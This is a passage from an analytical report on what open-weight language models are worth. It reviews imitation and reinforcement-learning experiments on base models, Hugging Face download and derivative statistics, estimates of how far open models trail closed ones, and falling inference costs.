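About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The group left out coding and non-English prompts because crowd workers could not judge them reliably. The workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The group also used GPT-4 as a judge, and its ratings showed the same trends. They stayed fairly flat as the group added imitation data and rose when the group used a larger base model.

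Fine-tuning on the broad imitation data did not improve scores on MMLU, programming problems or Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and some scores fell. The group also tried a much narrower kind of imitation, fine-tuning only on 6,000 questions and answers that they had ChatGPT write in the style of Natural Questions.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B, Natural Questions (%) | LLaMA 13B, Natural Questions (%) |
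|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions and answers like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31%. Fine-tuning on the narrow data therefore closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT, but only 5 points of the 14-point gap for LLaMA 7B. Answer format may explain part of the improvement. The test counts only exact matches, so a model that has learned to chat may lose points for wordy answers, and one that has learned to reply in two or three words may gain points.

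Gudibande and colleagues attribute the raters' enthusiasm to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the unmodified LLaMA did so 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT did when it answered a second time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model's explanation of a technical method had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, but was completely wrong. Raters who lacked expert knowledge or the time to check could easily miss such errors.

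The paper concludes that pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge, and that light fine-tuning teaches the model to draw on that knowledge. This is plausible because even 150 million fine-tuning tokens is about 1/6,700 of the trillion tokens Meta used to pretrain LLaMA 13B. The group therefore advised open-source developers to build better base models, and expected companies with their own strong base models to be harder to copy than companies that fine-tune somebody else's.

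This evidence is limited because the largest base had 13 billion weights and the group used size as a stand-in for quality. GPT-2 and LLaMA also differ in training text and architecture, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. The group acknowledged that they had tried only simple ways of collecting data and no reinforcement learning. The finding that a larger base helps more than more data also doesn't account for the resources each requires. Pretraining LLaMA 13B took 53,000 more GPU-hours than pretraining the 7B model. For someone who already had the files, the larger model only needed more memory and ran more slowly, so the advice to get a better base was much easier to follow with published weights.

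LIMA, a model that Chunting Zhou and colleagues at Meta described in May 2023, supports a similar view. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. People rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and those of text-davinci-003, the model that had written Alpaca's data, in 65%. The group inferred that nearly all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. The experiment is good evidence that a strong base model needs little data to become a pleasant assistant, but weaker evidence about knowledge, because the judges were again people choosing the answer they preferred.

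### Reinforcement learning and imitation on the same base

By 2025 developers were getting far larger gains from post-training than anyone had in these early experiments. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its V3 base model to solve mathematics and programming problems by reinforcement learning, without first showing it any worked solutions. For each question, the software samples 16 answers from the model and rewards those that are correct. It then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

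advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The starting model therefore has to get some problems right already.

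On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, V3's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, a far larger gain than any in the Berkeley study. Post-training also made up a larger share of the training cost than before. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 147,000 GPU-hours for the whole process, or $294,000 at an assumed $2 per hour. DeepSeek had reported $5.6 million for V3's final run, about 19 times as much. The corresponding ratio for LLaMA 7B and Alpaca was 3,400. Neither DeepSeek figure includes the preparatory experiments.

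But the same method had failed on weaker bases. DeepSeek first tried it on two models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, which did not improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. It saw gains only after switching to bases with 32 billion weights or more. Size was not the only factor, because a later run on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version of that model. (Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.)

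DeepSeek then compared reinforcement learning with imitation training on two copies of Qwen2.5-32B. It gave one copy more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned the other, without reinforcement learning, on 800,000 examples prepared with R1, its finished reasoning model.

| Test | Reinforcement learning (%) | Imitation of R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (school and competition mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
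| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Imitation did better on all four tests, so the Berkeley group's phrase "false promise" no longer fits imitation in general. Their more specific findings hold up better. DeepSeek's examples contained about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times the largest Berkeley set, and three quarters of the examples were mathematics or code, so this was a very large version of the narrow imitation that had worked in 2023. The examples also included the reasoning behind each answer, which ChatGPT conversations mostly did not. Qwen2.5-32B was also a much better base model than LLaMA 13B.

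DeepSeek fine-tuned six models on the same examples, which is close to a controlled test of the base weights. However, it adjusted the learning rate for each model, and one of the six had already been instruction-tuned.

| Starting model | AIME 2024 after imitation (%) | GPQA Diamond after imitation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 |
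| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 |

With identical data, the AIME scores range from 29% to 73%. They level off at around 14 billion weights, while the science scores keep rising up to the largest model. The smallest model beat GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models of 2024, on AIME (28.9% to 9.3%) but trailed it on GPQA (33.8% to 49.9%). A small base can apparently learn a method of solving problems from a stronger model, but it can't hold as many facts. This fits the Berkeley results, where the gaps in factual knowledge were the hardest to close.

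### Identical training on Qwen and Llama

Model size can't explain every difference between bases. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) applied the same reinforcement learning to Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two bases of about equal size. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of training Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

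The group suspected that Qwen had better problem-solving habits, so they looked for four in the models' answers: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama, even before the reinforcement learning. The group then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate Countdown solutions that showed these habits, and fine-tuned Llama on those solutions. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen.

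Two control experiments make the explanation convincing. When the group used examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholders, Llama stayed at 30 to 35%. When the examples had the right habits but wrong answers, Llama did as well as it did with correct answers. So the habits mattered, and neither the extra text nor the correctness of the answers explains the gain. The group got a similar result by pretraining Llama further on mathematical web pages selected for the same habits.

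A gap equal to half of Qwen's final score looked like an advantage of its weights, but fine-tuning Llama on a small set of examples removed it. Someone who knows what a model is missing can repair this kind of weakness with little data, while someone who only runs a standard training script would conclude that Llama was a bad base. But Countdown requires almost no knowledge and the experiment used only small models, so it gives little reason to think that a few examples could repair a base model that lacks facts.

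### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

If reinforcement learning only brings out what a base can already do, then the base sets a ceiling on what its holder can achieve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. To estimate it, they sampled *n* answers to a problem, counted the correct ones, *c*, and calculated the chance that a random selection of *k* answers includes at least one of them:

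pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers out of *n*. If 3 of 256 answers are correct, pass@1 is 1.2% but pass@128 is 88%. A large *k* therefore reveals abilities that a model shows only rarely.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on a set of difficult competition problems that the group had kept out of the training.

| Steps of reinforcement learning | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
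|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the chance of a correct answer at the first attempt, but reduced the number of problems the model could solve at least once in many attempts. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern with larger Qwen models, with Llama-3.1-8B, and in programming and visual problems. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a trained Qwen model solved 19 at least once, while its base model solved those 19 and four more. Six different reinforcement learning algorithms gave much the same result. By contrast, a copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned to imitate R1's solutions outscored its base model at every number of attempts *k*.

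A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number by luck. To check for this, the group read through the solutions to some of the hardest problems and found at least one valid argument for most of the ones the base model had solved. The pattern also appeared in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because a solution has to pass a set of tests.

A more practical objection is that a correct answer among 256 is useful only to someone who can recognise it. Where software can check the answers, as with many programming tasks, someone who has the weights can get a lot of use from a base model without fine-tuning by sampling many times. For other tasks, the first attempt matters most. Taking the most common answer helps only a little. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that doing so with 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score from 9.3% to 13.4%. Fine-tuning that makes rare successes routine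 can therefore make a useless model useful, even though it may not add a new ability in the sense used by Yue and colleagues.

The result may also depend on the amount and kind of training. The longest run in the table had 450 steps, while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, its first reasoning model, for 10,400. Raising the number of sampled answers per question from 8 to 32 helped slightly at large *k*, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger runs would overtake the base. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if the training problems follow a planned order. Order could matter because, under the advantage formula, a problem that the base never solves teaches it nothing at first, but may become solvable after practice on easier ones. The ceiling that Yue and colleagues measured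 is therefore best read as a limit on the training methods of early 2025.

### Gains from random rewards

Another experiment showed that much of an apparent training gain can come from the base model. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2, an open model from another developer, improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

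Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that limits how far one training step can change the probability of a token. They argue that clipping favours what the model already tends to write, and Qwen tends to reason in computer code, which suits these problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to memorization. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The same paper shows that much of Qwen's improvement was recovery of performance lost to the test format. The standard test wraps each question in a chat template that the base model had not learned to handle. The base model already scored about as well without the template as the trained model did with it.

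Later papers have not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the memory explanation, hypothesizing that such training switches Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are, and reports no overlap between its own training problems and the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. That lack of overlap does not by itself rule out that Qwen had seen the test questions. Other experiments have produced gains from random rewards on models outside the Qwen family, which counts against any explanation that relies only on Qwen's peculiarities. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes using random rewards as a measuring tool, since any gain from them must come from the starting model and the prompts, not from feedback about correctness.

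Under all these explanations, some of what looks like an effect of post-training in a simple before-and-after comparison comes from the base model. They also cast some doubt on the other results with Qwen. The base models that Yue and colleagues tested may have succeeded within 256 attempts partly through memorization, at least on older problems. This is less of a concern for their results on recent programming contests and on Llama.

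### From test scores to the worth of a model

Qwen2.5-32B scored 25.6 points higher on AIME after imitating R1 than after reinforcement learning, but nobody can put a dollar value on that difference without knowing the demand for a better solver of competition problems, the price of running the model, and how soon a rival will release something better. The value also depends on what the holder could have used instead. Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.4% on AIME after imitation training, far above GPT-4o, but anyone could also download Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is slightly smaller and scored 55.5% after the same training. The Llama weights therefore had no additional value to a holder who cared only about competition mathematics.

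Strategic worth is even further from what these tests measure. It depends on how long a set of weights keeps its holder ahead of competitors and on what those competitors can build themselves. The experiments mostly used base models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights that anyone could download, so having them gave no one a lead over competitors.

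## Download, derivative and benchmark data on later open-weight models

Public records of downloads, derivative models and benchmark scores help show how many people wanted the models that came after LLaMA and how soon they switched to others, though each kind of record leaves out a good deal. Experiments can't answer either question, but they can show what a base model is capable of after a certain amount of training.

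### From Llama 2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, and this time it published the weights itself. In September 2023 the French company Mistral AI released Mistral 7B, which the research group Epoch AI lists as unrestricted, whereas LLaMA's licence had barred commercial use. The table gives the main releases since then, with dates mostly from Epoch AI and from Lambert and Brand's *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models.

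| Model | Developer | Weights published | Size (billions of weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Meta | 2023 | 7, 13 and 70 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI | September 2023 | 7 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | 8 and 70 |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | July 2024 | 8, 70 and 405 |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | September 2024 | 0.5 to 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 671 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 671 |
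| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 0.6 to 235 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | Mid-2025 | 1,000 |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | August 2025 | About 20 and 117 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2,800 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 2,800 |

Kimi K3 was available as a paid service before its weights were public. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website) on its launch day. Moonshot AI published the weights eleven days later, along with a technical report and some of the software it had used for training, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

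The largest of these models are "mixtures of experts". Their layers contain many separate blocks of weights, and a small routing component picks a few blocks for each token. Anyone running such a model needs enough memory for all the weights but only enough computing power for the chosen ones. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, or less than 4%, according to the news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). The report also gives the file size as about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, far too much for a consumer graphics card.

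Moonshot AI built K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further instead of pretraining a new base. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes much more post-training, mainly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. On the company's own test of long coding projects, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company announced the model in late October 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, in early November. The K3 base therefore gained value within three months of its release, and part of that gain was available to anyone able to post-train a model of this size.

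### Counting models and downloads

Most public figures on the use of open weights come from Hugging Face. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the descriptions of all 1.86 million models then on the site. They built family trees from the tags that uploaders can add to name the model they started from. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads using the company's internal logs. Lambert and Brand took daily snapshots of the public download counters, but only for about 1,500 leading language models.

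| Study | Models | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | 1.86 million of all kinds | Links between models that uploaders recorded | One snapshot in 2025 |
| Longpre and colleagues | 851,000 of all kinds | At most one download per user per day; 2.2 billion in total | June 2020 to August 2025 |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models | Every request for a model's files; 2.04 billion in total | November 2023 to March 2026 |

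Download figures vary widely with the method used to count them. Chinese models account for 56% of downloads in Lambert and Brand's data. In the data of Longpre and colleagues, they account for 17% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, because that dataset also includes image generators, speech models and small classifiers. Guangming Online cites a Hugging Face figure of 41% over the past year. The totals differ even more. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) gives an official count of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models, while Lambert and Brand counted 1.15 billion up to March 2026. The two counts are eight months apart, but different definitions probably explain more of the gap. Comparisons within one dataset are much safer than comparisons between two, and no single total deserves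 much trust. Even *The ATOM Report* gives "over 3 billion" in one place and 2.04 billion in another.

Automatic downloads inflate the counts. Software developers set up tests that fetch a small model every time someone changes the code. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, test it with OPT-125M, a tiny version of Meta's old OPT model, which adds downloads to a model that hardly anyone uses. To reduce this effect, Longpre and colleagues ignored repeat downloads on the same day and models with fewer than 200 downloads. For some analyses, they also counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation, because they assumed that most later downloads are automatic. This rule is sensible for studying trends, but it excludes downloads by people who still use a two-year-old model.

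Lambert and Brand report that cumulative downloads grew sixfold in the year to March 2026, from 339 million to 2.04 billion. Part of this growth may come from a change in method, because they removed suspicious spikes from their figures up to July 2025 but used unfiltered counts from August on.

Other problems lower the counts. Cloud providers keep their own copies for customers, and some users get their files from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. The counts also leave out private derivatives, which may well be the most valuable. Lambert and Brand argue that the usage measures still correlate strongly and show the same trends. That supports using the data to track broad shifts in popularity, but it can't correct for use that none of the measures capture.

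### Family trees and repackaged models

A derivative can be anything from a carefully trained new product to a compressed copy. Laufer and colleagues illustrate this with IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were quantized copies and five were fine-tuned models. All the later generations came from two of the fine-tuned models.

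The ten largest families gained models slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. Some lineages reached nearly 40 generations, but in many families most models were derived directly from the original. The family trees leave out every model whose uploader didn't record its parent. They also count different sizes of the same release, such as two sizes of Qwen1.5, as separate families.

Many uploaders put little work into describing their derivatives. The text accompanying a derivative is on average about half as long as its parent's, and for around 30% of derivatives it mentions automatic generation. Laufer and colleagues also found that in 15% of about 320,000 parent–child pairs, the child had a different licence from its parent, usually a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the original terms, yet Gemma derivatives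 often carry a standard licence with no such requirement. Some of these changes may be careless defaults rather than deliberate choices, but either way, licence terms seem to have limited what people did with published weights less than the developers intended.

Simple repackaging can matter a great deal to users. The organisation lmstudio-community converts other developers' models into compact formats that run on ordinary computers. Longpre and colleagues found that it received 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen. Together with two similar groups, comfy and mlx-community, it accounted for over 22%. Quantized models made up 12.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 3.8% in 2024.

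These intermediaries do for newer models what Gerganov and TheBloke did for LLaMA. Their popularity suggests that many users get little value from a weight file until someone has converted it to run on their machines. Converting it costs very little compared with pretraining, and once one person has done it, everyone can use the result.

### How quickly users changed base

Lambert and Brand leave out most of this repackaging when they count derivatives, because they exclude copies in the common formats for local use and models with five or fewer downloads. Their figures are therefore a better guide to which base models people chose for further training.

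Mistral's models were the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Llama's share was 25% in November 2023 and peaked at 44% in August 2024, the month after Llama 3.1 came out. By February 2026 it had fallen to 11%. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. *The ATOM Report* dates Qwen's lead to June 2024 but attributes most of that month's spike to spam, so the release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024 is the more convincing turning point.

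The figures are shares of newly uploaded models, and the total was growing, so Llama's share could fall without people deleting old derivatives or making fewer new ones. But someone starting a project in 2026 was much less likely to choose Llama than someone starting eighteen months earlier. Qwen's wide range of sizes, Alibaba's frequent releases and Meta's infrequent ones probably contributed. Switching base models also took little work. An adapter for Llama does not work on Qwen, but a user who has kept the training examples can run the same script on the new model.

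OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many models through one account, gave Lambert and Brand monthly figures for its ten most used open models. Meta's share of those models' tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero in August, when none of its models were in the top ten. But cumulative downloads of Llama still rose from 324 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026. In May 2026, almost two years after its release, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was still the most downloaded model with 7 to 9 billion weights.

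OpenRouter customers can switch models by changing a line of text, which would explain why they left first. People who run a model inside a working product have less reason to replace it, and automated systems will keep downloading it until someone changes their settings. OpenRouter is also not a representative sample. Longpre and colleagues decided against using it because its users and selection of models are limited, and because its usage is skewed towards models that customers can't easily buy elsewhere.

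A model's download count is weak evidence of its marginal value. Qwen3-4B had 46 million downloads by May 2026, but without it, users could have downloaded Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B or other free models of about the same size. Users moved quickly from Mistral to Llama to Qwen, which also suggests that most of them had close substitutes. Having some good open base model may be very valuable even though any particular one adds little.

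### Why small models dominate the counts

About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Models with 7 to 9 billion weights alone made up a third. Hardware is the most obvious reason. At 4 bits per weight, an 8-billion-weight model takes 4 gigabytes of memory and fits on many home computers. K3.1 Pro needs 350 times as much memory at the same precision.

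Automatic downloads also favour small models, because developers who only want to check that a program works will choose the model that loads fastest. Lambert and Brand estimate that a model with 1.5 billion weights routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all models from OpenAI, Moonshot AI, Mistral, NVIDIA and two other developers combined.

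To compare models of different sizes and ages more fairly, Lambert and Brand introduce a relative measure:

relative adoption = downloads by a given day after release ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model of similar size by the same day

Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000 downloads after a week, compared with 24,000 for the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age, which gives it a score of about 7. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months. It was far more successful for its size than Qwen3.5-4B, although its 38 million downloads by May 2026 are fewer than those of many small models. The score of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.6 after a week to 9.6 after three months.

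What developers offer only partly explains the preference for small models. Longpre and colleagues found that the average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A small number of very large models pulled up the average. The median is so low partly because the dataset includes many models that only sort or index text and images. The models that developers created were larger on average than the ones people downloaded, and Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers are building bigger models than most users can run.

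Large models are still heavily used, but mostly through companies that host them for paying customers, and each host needs only one copy. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 accounted for up to 75.6% of the tokens in OpenRouter's open-model figures in June 2025, yet all of DeepSeek's models together had only 128 million downloads by the following January. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, released a model with 309 billion weights in December 2025. A month later, the model accounted for 27.2% of the tokens, with no matching rise in downloads. By November 2026, OpenRouter customers were using 119 trillion tokens a week from Chinese models, according to People's Daily.

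Token counts measure activity better than downloads do, but they are also a poor measure of value. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 (from the Chinese company Z.ai) can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. The claim about R1 is surely exaggerated, given how many tokens people paid for. But a trillion tokens of idle conversation may well be worth less to users than a much smaller number used to fix software.

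### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of a set of weights also depends on how soon something as good becomes free. Several groups estimate this by measuring how many months open models lag behind closed ones. The simplest method, which yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses, starts with an open model's release date and its score on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis:

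lag = release date of the open model − earliest date on which a closed model had scored as high

Epoch AI uses its own index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and allows for uncertainty in them:

1. Take one day in the period under study and find the open model with the highest score so far.
2. Create many alternative versions of the benchmark data by resampling the real results at random, and recalculate every model's score in each.
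3. Compare the open model with each closed model that had led the field. If the open model wins in at least 5% of the versions, count it as having plausibly caught up.
4. Find the most recent date on which the leading model was one that the open model had caught up with. The time since then is that day's lag.
5. Repeat for every day and take the average.

This gave an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. The 5% rule favors open models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's. For example, Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. The best estimates therefore put K2.6 at least five months behind, but the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap widely. The average score gap was 8 points, about the same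 as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Two government bodies that test AI models have also made estimates: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The table lists their results alongside those of Epoch AI and yaroslavvb, and the most recent estimate, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

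| Source | Open model or period | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General capability | About 6 months |
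| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Scores of earlier closed models | 93 days |

Estimates of the lag for GLM-5.2 alone range from about three to seven months. The choice of tests explains much of this variation. *DeepSeek V4* had the longest lag, and CAISI's tests for it included two sets of questions that the developers could not have trained on. *How far behind are open models?* compares private and public tests across 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 8 to 10 months on the private ones and 4 to 6 months on the public ones. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. For an unusual task, the gap is therefore probably closer to eight months than to three.

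Results for K3.1 Pro support the same conclusion. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of command-line work, it scored 65.7%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. But 问舟 reports that it ranked only 13th overall on Agent Arena, which scores models on signs of success or frustration in real work sessions. It was still the best open model there, and well ahead of K3.

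The lag in months also does not show how far ahead the leading models are at any one time. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, while Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. Kimi K3 ranked third on that index in July 2026, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, ranked fourth in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. By early December the best closed models led K3.1 Pro by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap can change in a day, narrowing with a new open release and widening with a new closed one. Closed developers may also have stronger unreleased models, which no public comparison includes.

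Open models overtake each other quickly too. GLM-5.1 beat Kimi K2.5 on Epoch AI's index ten weeks after K2.5 came out, and Kimi K2.6 beat GLM-5.1 thirteen days later, though by less than the uncertainty in the scores. Smaller models often overtake larger ones. Falcon-40B, released in May 2023 by a research institute in the United Arab Emirates, scored 103.5. Four months later, Mistral 7B scored 111.4 with less than a fifth of the weights. By June 2024, Google's open Gemma 2 9B was within about two points of the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models of any kind within a year.

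For some uses, a lag of several months hardly matters. Epoch AI had GLM 5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Someone with this aim would gain little from a better model unless it was cheaper, faster or able to attack harder targets.

### Falling running costs

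Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If that rate held, a workload that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and about $6 in two.

Suppose a firm uses a downloaded model to translate documents. Running it costs $1,000 a month, and the cheapest equally good service charges $3,000, so the weights are worth $2,000 a month to the firm. If the service's price falls at the average rate while the firm's own costs stay the same, the price will be about $1,580 after three months, and the weights will be worth $580 a month. After a little over five months, the service will cost the same as running the model, and the weights will be worth nothing to the firm. The firm is no worse off, because it can keep its model or switch to the service, and it will soon save money by switching.

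This calculation assumes that the firm cares only about cost. If, like the insurer in the earlier example, it can't use an outside service, the weights keep their value until better or cheaper ones become available. The calculation also uses the fall in the cost of reaching a fixed score. A firm that needs the best available translation each month will compare its old model with newer, better ones, and may find the old one useless even before it becomes expensive.

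Running cost is also an imperfect proxy for worth because it does not measure the benefit to the user. A model that costs a cent to run can prevent a very expensive mistake. Prices also reflect profits, discounts and sometimes losses that a company accepts to win customers. Prices per token can mislead because models differ in how many tokens they produce. K3.1 Pro produced 150 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports a cost per task, which was $2.11 for K3.1 Pro.

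### What users save with open models

Open models are usually cheaper than the best closed ones. According to Guangming Online, Moonshot AI charged a third as much for Kimi K3 as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5. Axios reports that K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8 and ranked above it for general text.

An estimate by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), allows a rough calculation for the whole market. Longpre and colleagues cite their finding that closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. For every $100 that customers spend, $95 therefore goes on 80 units of closed usage, at $1.19 each, and $5 on 20 units of open usage, at $0.25 each. The average price of closed usage is nearly five times as high. (Longpre and colleagues also write that open models cost a sixth as much to deploy.)

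If customers moved all their usage to open models at the current average price, they would pay $25 instead of $100. This 75% saving is an upper limit that rests on the strong assumptions that open models would do every task equally well, switching would be free, and hosts would serve five times as much usage at the same price. Customers already save an estimated $18.75 for every $100 of total spending, since the 20 units of open usage cost $5 and would have cost $23.75 at the average closed price.

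Even that second figure is probably too high, because without open models, customers would often have chosen a cheap closed model or none at all. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model in its tests. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. But revenue figures exclude people who run models on their own machines, including those whose data must stay on site. Some of them may gain more from open weights than any customer who pays a host.

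Closed models kept four fifths of usage despite a much higher average price. Some customers may have stayed out of habit or for better support and software, and others may not have trusted a Chinese model. But many were presumably paying for the extra capability, which suggests that a lead of a few months can be worth several times the price of an open-weight model to customers who need it.

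## Users who could not train a large model

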